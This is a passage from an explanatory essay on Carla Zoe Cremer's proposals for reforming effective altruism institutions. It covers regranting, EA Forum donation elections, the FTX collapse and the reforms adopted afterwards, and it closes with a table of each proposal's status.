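One commenter expected democratic institutions to have even worse flaws than the existing ones, but wanted to try them in parallel because two flawed structures are better than one. A new fund might pay for critical work that the existing funders would refuse. Another replied that this depends on the new fund having different blind spots, since otherwise it would only divert money from better grant-makers. Page's identity supports the same point when applied to funders.

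Whitaker suggested starting with EA Funds, which pools many people's donations and belonged more to the community than a private foundation did. But at least one donor said they would stop giving to their current fund if it replaced its expert grant-makers with a more democratic process, though they would welcome a separate community fund. A third idea was to let members run an organisation while its board kept a veto, either over everything or over grants above a certain size. That would limit the damage from a takeover, but the board could still block the grants that mattered most.

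Perhaps the least risky suggestion was to let the community vote on grants that Open Philanthropy considered just above or below its funding threshold. Its staff are nearly indifferent about whether to fund those grants, so by their own estimate a mistaken vote would do little harm.

Moskovitz would not commit large sums in advance, because he did not expect a community panel to choose better than Open Philanthropy. He told the reformers that they could start small with other donors without his approval, and that if the grants looked good, the new fund could become a candidate for Open Philanthropy's money. He also suggested an appeals board for complaints about conflicts of interest or retaliation. Open Philanthropy would keep its formal power but would have strong reasons to defer to the board. The board resembled Cremer's idea of having a random sample check an existing committee, but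 it needed a much smaller electorate.

### What happened in practice

Sam Bankman-Fried's money paid for the largest trial of spreading decisions more widely. The Future Fund (2022) reported in June that it had set aside over $100 million for more than 100 regranters, with budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars each. Regranters proposed grants, and the fund's staff screened them for possible harm and conflicts of interest, usually approving them within 72 hours. By mid-June, regranters had made 168 grants worth about $31 million, including one that paid for prizes in the 2022 criticism contest.

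Staff thought that most of these were opportunities they would otherwise have missed, and that regranting took less than half as much of their time per dollar as open applications. But control remained more concentrated than the number of regranters suggests. More than half of them had made no grants yet, and 11 grants accounted for $23 million of the $31 million. The staff's own picks came to about $73 million. Staff also said they would probably have been happy to make about 80% of the regrants, by value, without especially deferring to the regranter.

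Cremer was pleased to see the programme but, writing as CarlaZoeC, said that as far as she knew it had no academic rigour, data collection or measures of how well it worked. This was a little harsh, since the fund had compared outcomes with its expectations, randomly assigned some people to different versions of the programme, and planned a systematic review for October. Still, the June findings were the staff's own impressions of grants only a few months old, and FTX collapsed in November.

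Regranting is also more exposed than voting to the unilateralist's curse, which a commenter on *Issues with centralised grantmaking* warned about. If many people can each fund a project alone, a harmful project needs support from only the most optimistic of them, whereas a majority vote would require support from most. The Future Fund addressed this risk by having its staff screen every grant, which also kept the final decision with them. Manifund, a funding platform, later ran its own regranting round with $1.5 million from an anonymous donor.

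Actual voting has involved much less money. Since 2023 the EA Forum has held donation elections, in which users pay into a common fund and vote on which charities receive it.

| Election | Voters | Money distributed | Winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 341 | $34,856 | Rethink Priorities, Charity Entrepreneurship's Incubated Charities Fund, EA Animal Welfare Fund |
| 2024 | 485 | $25,599 | Rethink Priorities, EA Animal Welfare Fund, Shrimp Welfare Project |
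| 2025 | 314 | $15,213 | EA Animal Welfare Fund, Shrimp Welfare Project, Against Malaria Foundation |

The EA Forum settled who could vote in its donation election by accepting anyone whose account predated the announcement (*Donation Election (2025)*). CEA matched only the first $5,000 of donations, and with so little money at stake, there was little reason to try to take over the vote. In *Donation Election 2025 Winners*, Tremlett (2025) reported that only 44 people had donated.

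The elections come closer to Cremer's design than regranting does, because they combine a small pot with public discussion and a vote. The organisers publish the anonymised ballots, so others can check how much the voting rule affects the result. The 2024 election used ranked-choice voting, which repeatedly eliminates the charity with the fewest first choices and passes its ballots to the voters' next choices. According to *2024 Donation Election Results* (2024), Rethink Priorities won the largest share, although only 32 people ranked it first. The Against Malaria Foundation had 44 first places and Pause AI US had 43, but neither won anything. One commenter complained that this method ignores many of the voters' preferences. Another counted every preference and found the same three winners in a different order.

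But nobody gave experts extra weight, chose a panel by lot or tried quadratic voting, and the organisers did not compare the voters' choices with those of a professional committee given the same money. The results do hint at how the two might differ. In 2024, voters supported the Shrimp Welfare Project after Good Ventures, the foundation behind Open Philanthropy, had withdrawn from shrimp welfare. Supporters of parallel funds had hoped for this, although the charity had already covered its overheads and programme costs until the end of 2026. In all three elections, voters also gave a share to the EA Animal Welfare Fund, where expert grant-makers decide how to spend it.

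## After the FTX collapse, whether the reforms would have helped and which were adopted

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. Its leaders had used customers' deposits to prop up Alameda Research, a trading firm Bankman-Fried had also founded. A US court later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and sentenced him to 25 years in prison. The Future Fund could not pay the grants it had promised, and people who had already received its money faced possible claims from the bankruptcy estate.

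MacAskill resigned as an unpaid adviser to the fund and publicly condemned Bankman-Fried. He had once thought worries about people misusing EA ideas were speculative, but now wrote, "I was probably wrong," and said the movement would have to work out how to make a repeat less likely. Journalists quoted Cremer widely, and some members called on the movement to adopt her proposed reforms. Jan Kulveit objected that a scandal does not vindicate criticisms that were mostly tangential to it.

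### Whether the reforms would have helped

Cremer did not claim to have predicted the fraud. She told *The New Yorker* that specific risks are hard to foresee and that she had not aimed her measures at any one of them. But she believed the crash would have been less likely if the movement had rewarded whistleblowers or depended less on a few donors. On the forum she added that the measures had been good ideas before FTX and that its collapse did not prove them right. With the measures in place, somebody might have spoken up, fewer people might have taken the money, or more cautious people might have had a say in whether to take it.

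Kulveit thought the reforms clearly would not have prevented or influenced the collapse, and complained that nobody praising them had worked out how they would have. Preventing the fraud and limiting the damage to the movement are separate questions, because a measure that could never have stopped Bankman-Fried from taking customers' deposits might still have made EA institutions less dependent on him.

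Kulveit was almost certainly right about prevention. An FTX employee who reported the fraud would already have had protection under US law and could have received millions of dollars from the Securities and Exchange Commission. A charity's scheme could not have matched that, and would have had to pass the report straight to the authorities. Another commenter guessed that only four people at the top of FTX and Alameda knew of the fraud. Cremer had also designed her scheme for members of EA organisations, not for employees of a cryptocurrency exchange. Zach Robinson, who took over the US half of Effective Ventures in January 2023, described the charities' own inquiry in *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures* (2024). He wrote that the law firm Mintz reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents and found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures had known of the fraud,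 which suggests that its staff had no fraud to report.

Disclosure would not have exposed the fraud either, since FTX's support for the movement was public and a list of funders doesn't show where their money came from. After the collapse, Effective Ventures began checking the background of anyone likely to give more than $50,000. Robinson thought even these checks would probably have missed FTX, because finding the fraud would have required at least an expert financial audit.

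Cremer's case is better on exposure. She asked whether leaders had exchanged warnings about Bankman-Fried on a private Slack channel, and whether several organisations had refused FTX money without disclosing why. People who made plans around FTX grants would have wanted to know about either. She did not establish that either had happened, but other people reported early doubts. Tara Mac Aulay co-founded Alameda with Bankman-Fried. After the collapse, her husband wrote that she and many others had left in early 2018, at least partly over concerns about Bankman-Fried's business ethics. The anonymous reformers of January 2023 recalled a forum comment that gave reasons to be wary of him. Other users downvoted it heavily, and its author eventually deleted it.

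Kulveit's argument does not cover people like these, who doubted a donor's character but had no proof of a crime. The Securities and Exchange Commission does not pay for such doubts, and one forum user who looked up the law concluded that it would have protected only people who knew of specific, clear fraud. Cremer's scheme would have supported anyone disclosing information in the public interest, so it could have helped people who only had doubts. Some grantees might then have declined the money or kept more of it in reserve. Many would probably have accepted it anyway, since professional investors with far more at stake had trusted FTX.

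The 50% funding target would have come too late. FTX collapsed nine months after Cremer's meeting with MacAskill, and an institution that cut its reliance on EA funding evenly over five years would have cut it by only 7.5% in that time (50% × 9/60). Kulveit also argued that the Future Fund had looked like a big step away from dependence on Open Philanthropy, so anyone who wanted more diverse funding in 2022 had a reason to accept its grants. This is a good objection to general calls for more donors, but not to Cremer's proposal, because in *EA Structural Reforms* she asked institutions to rely less on "EA funding sources", and FTX was one of those.

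Kulveit concluded that refusing FTX money was the only way to have had much less of it. Another commenter noted that each organisation decides for itself which donors to accept. A collective refusal would therefore need a blacklist, and whoever kept the list would have the kind of power Cremer wanted to reduce. Effective Ventures now keeps such a list for its own projects, and at least one project has decided against approaching a donor because of the new checks.

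Ordinary financial controls would probably have limited the damage more than any reform Cremer proposed. In 2022 some Effective Ventures projects spent money that the FTX Foundation had promised but not yet paid, using up unrestricted funds that nobody had allocated to them. Robinson called this a clear mistake. Protos' *FTX-funded charity Effective Ventures to shut down in the UK* reports that Effective Ventures also had to return $26.8 million to the FTX estate. Cremer had not asked for reserves or for a ban on spending grants before they were paid.

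Lukas Gloor remained sceptical of the proposals but thought Cremer deserved significant credit for the general direction of her criticism. In August 2022 she had tweeted that the movement was unwilling to adopt institutional safeguards and relied on an image of itself as well-intentioned and intelligent. The collapse is much better evidence for that criticism than for any particular reform.

### Pressure for reform in 2023

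The anonymous reformers, about ten people, published a critique of more than 20,000 words in January 2023. They had written most of it before FTX fell, and said they had reached most of their criticisms independently of one another. Several of these criticisms resembled Cremer's. The reformers thought that "value-aligned" meant, in practice, agreeing with a set of views the central institutions promoted, and that dependence on a few funders kept people quiet. They also thought, as she had in 2020, that the movement welcomed small corrections but resisted deep criticism. Funders' promises of tolerance did not reassure them, because grant-makers know one another and an applicant with unorthodox views might lose every source of money.

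One reader objected that effective altruism was being held to a standard that comparable organisations do not meet. The Gates Foundation, for example, does not appear to set aside money to hire its own critics, and most large funders do not let the public choose their grants. This comparison weakens the case for a counter-foundation and collective grant-making, but not for whistleblower policies or conflict-of-interest rules, which ordinary charities normally have.

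A more official effort began in April, when Julia Wise of CEA's community health team and Ozzie Gooen, who ran the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, announced a task force in *Seeking expertise to improve EA organizations* (Wise and Gooen, 2023). It would recommend reforms but would not examine what had happened with FTX. Sam Donald of Open Philanthropy joined them. They soon dropped the name "task force" because it made the project sound more official than it was.

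The work behind *Project on organizational reforms in EA* (Wise, Gooen and Donald, 2023) took about two person-months. Wise interviewed around 20 people in six countries and catalogued nearly every EA Forum post on reform from the past year. The team reported few clear improvements, since thoughtful people often disagreed about whether a change would help or do harm. A wider range of funders seemed more clearly good to them, but harder to achieve. They advised some organisations on their boards and wrote guidance on conflicts of interest for grant-makers. They left larger projects to others, including a full investigation of the movement's links with FTX.

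This was a small effort for a movement that spent hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Wise, Gooen and Donald disclosed in their *Update on project on reforms at EA organizations* that two of them worked for CEA and Open Philanthropy, which were among the institutions that reformers most wanted to change. They also published a list of further projects, including an alternative to CEA's community health team for complaints about leaders at Effective Ventures or Open Philanthropy. They wrote that people should not expect a team to police its own bosses and main funders.

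MacAskill gave his own explanation for the slow pace of reform in a 2023 post on centralisation. Open Philanthropy supplied around 70% of the money for building the movement, and Effective Ventures housed most of the projects doing this work, but nobody was in charge of the whole movement. Calls for "EA" to do something therefore had little effect unless they named a person or organisation. He wrote that when something had not happened, it was often just because nobody had tried. He was nervous that readers would think he was disavowing responsibility.

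His explanation fits the parts of Cremer's list that she addressed to every EA institution. It fits her February 2022 email much less well, since that asked a particular team to hire someone to run a trial. The lack of a leader also did not stop individual institutions from reforming themselves. Robinson understood that the Effective Ventures boards had begun to discuss reforms before the collapse, but mostly did not act until afterwards.

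MacAskill favoured somewhat more decentralisation overall. He wanted more large donors, a new regranting programme and independence for some Effective Ventures projects, and he planned to leave the board of the UK charity after 11 years.

### Reporting concerns and conflicts of interest

Effective Ventures already had a whistleblowing policy in 2022, but it had no clear procedure and some employees may not have known about it. This weakens Kulveit's point that many EA organisations already had such policies. After the collapse, Effective Ventures made the policy easier to find, named several contacts, some more involved in the movement than others, and let staff write anonymously to both boards. It also told UK staff where to get independent advice. It did not promise absolute confidentiality, because an investigation may require the whistleblower's name.

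Open Philanthropy added a reporting channel through EthicsPoint to its contact page. Employees of its grantees can use it to report concerns outside their own organisation, but it is less useful for complaints about Open Philanthropy itself.

Neither change amounts to the scheme Cremer proposed. Wise's *Resource on whistleblowing and other ways of escalating concerns* (2023) set out where people could report problems and listed further gaps in legal protection, such as for disclosures to the media and reports about an organisation the whistleblower does not work for. Wise discussed financial support but did not set up a fund, because it was unclear who should qualify in cases other than financial fraud. One forum commenter suggested covering only the losses a whistleblower suffers, such as a lost job or grant, to avoid rewarding false accusations. This would have been close to Cremer's version.

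Wise and colleagues also suggested that an organisation could exempt a particular whistleblowing platform from its confidentiality agreements, so that staff would know they could use it safely. A lawyer they consulted thought this was possible. They also suggested that funders could announce that they would strongly disapprove of organisations that retaliated against whistleblowers. But whistleblowing is hard to separate from a breach of confidence that serves no public interest.

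The case for better conflict-of-interest rules was easier to make because the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, had investigated the UK half of Effective Ventures. When the inquiry opened in December 2022, it concerned a charity with two trustees who had held roles in FTX's philanthropy. Nick Beckstead had run the FTX Foundation, and MacAskill had advised the Future Fund. In *Charity Inquiry* (2024), the Commission found no evidence of unmanaged conflicts over FTX money, or that any trustee had acted against the charity's interests. But it also found that people could not always tell whether the two were acting for the charity or for the FTX Foundation. The charity had given trustees no formal training on conflicts, and until October 2022 it had not required them to disclose potential conflicts when they joined.

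Effective Ventures now asks board members to declare conflicts when they join, once a year and whenever they vote. All staff must report personal relationships that affect hiring, management or grant-making. The grant-making requirement is closest to what Cremer wanted, but Robinson described reporting within the organisation, so applicants may still not know about a grant-maker's ties. The 2023 project offered other funders similar guidance, but Wise and colleagues warned that a weak policy may encourage people to disclose conflicts without changing their decisions.

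### The break-up of Effective Ventures

In December 2023 Effective Ventures announced that all its projects would become independent. *EV updates* described this as a step to "decentralize the effective altruism ecosystem". Most projects wanted to leave. Under the shared structure, a lawsuit over one project's donor threatened all the others, and a few board members had to supervise about a dozen organisations. As a separate charity, each project can have a board with more time for it.

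The process was supposed to take up to two years. It took longer for the UK charity, whose accounts dated the wind-down to "2026 or beyond", according to Protos' *FTX-linked Effective Ventures sells UK manor at $14.5M loss*. Each departing project can keep, revise or drop the policies that Effective Ventures wrote after 2022, so the improvements may not all last.

The break-up spread legal risk and management across more organisations, but it did not give them new funders. It also did not move decisions from chief executives to a wider group, which Cremer had suggested in List B. Instead, Effective Ventures' two charities, which had no chief executives before the collapse, each hired one because their boards were too slow in a crisis.

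### Dependence on a few funders

In late 2024 a forum contributor estimated that Open Philanthropy had supplied 89% of EA funding in 2023 ($691 million of about $778 million). The estimate left out $318 million attributed to GiveWell, much of which comes from people outside the movement. Including it lowers Open Philanthropy's share to 63%, though some of the GiveWell money may have come from Open Philanthropy and been counted twice.

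The contributor argued that most organisations could not diversify soon. If one funder provides 89% of all the money, organisations must on average get 89% of their income from it, weighted by budget. A small charity can rely less on that funder without changing the average much, but the large ones cannot all do so. Members who took high-paying jobs to donate might give $25–50 million a year, which is too little to make much difference. This supports Kulveit's claim that concentrated wealth leads to concentrated giving.

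But the calculation assumes that all the money comes from within the movement, whereas Cremer meant the target to make organisations look outside it. The contributor doubted that outsiders would pay for shrimp welfare or for CEA. A commenter replied that many EA organisations do not try to approach other funders, and that learning to persuade them would be good practice. Cremer had originally given much the same reason for the target.

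*Funding Diversification is a Tradeoff* pointed out that an organisation that wants several donors must either spend more time raising money or accept a smaller budget, because the most sympathetic donor is usually the quickest to ask. Organisations that grow fast therefore tend to end up with one main funder. The paper still concluded that diversification was worthwhile.

Cremer's five-year period for meeting the target ends in early 2027. No EA institution is known to have adopted the target, and totals for the whole movement cannot show whether a particular charity has met it.

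### The record by December 2026

| Reform | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower protection | Partly adopted | Better policies at Effective Ventures and a reporting channel at Open Philanthropy, but no known shared scheme or support fund |
| Funding sources on every website | Unknown | No known common rule; not among the reforms that Robinson listed |
| Conflict-of-interest reporting in grant-making | Partly adopted | Internal reporting at Effective Ventures; guidance from Wise and colleagues |
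| 50% less reliance on EA funders | No known adoption | Open Philanthropy still dominant in 2023; results for individual charities unknown |
| Collective decisions on grants | Rejected for large sums, tried with small ones | Moskovitz's refusal to commit money in advance; EA Forum donation elections |
| Debates in place of fireside chats | Unknown | No known change of policy at EA Global |
| Openness about EA Global admissions and the Coordination Forum | Unknown | Some informal disclosure about the forum by MacAskill |
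| Annual vote on concerns, with a promised response | No known adoption | No central organisation known to have made the promise |
| Decisions taken away from chief executives (List B) | Not adopted at Effective Ventures | New chief executives at both charities |
| Counter-foundation (List B) | No known adoption | Investigation team still only an idea in 2023 |

MacAskill's disclosure was useful but voluntary. In the 2023 post he described the Coordination Forum and named 17 people, including himself, whom he considered senior figures in the movement. All of them had worked at Open Philanthropy or held senior positions at Effective Ventures. He also said he would stop giving opening and closing talks at EA Global for the time being, so that people would stop seeing him as the face of the movement. Cremer had wanted conferences to show leaders less deference, but his decision applied only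 to himself.

None of the institutions is known to have credited Cremer with a change. Wise read so many posts about reform that she very probably came across Cremer's ideas, but she also read many similar proposals from other people. Robinson attributed the changes at Effective Ventures to the FTX crisis, the scrutiny that followed and, for the harassment policies, allegations against a board member. The reason for requiring new trustees to disclose conflicts is less clear. The UK charity introduced that requirement in October 2022, a month before FTX collapsed and eight months after Cremer met MacAskill, who was then one of its trustees. The regulator's findings don't link the requirement to either event.
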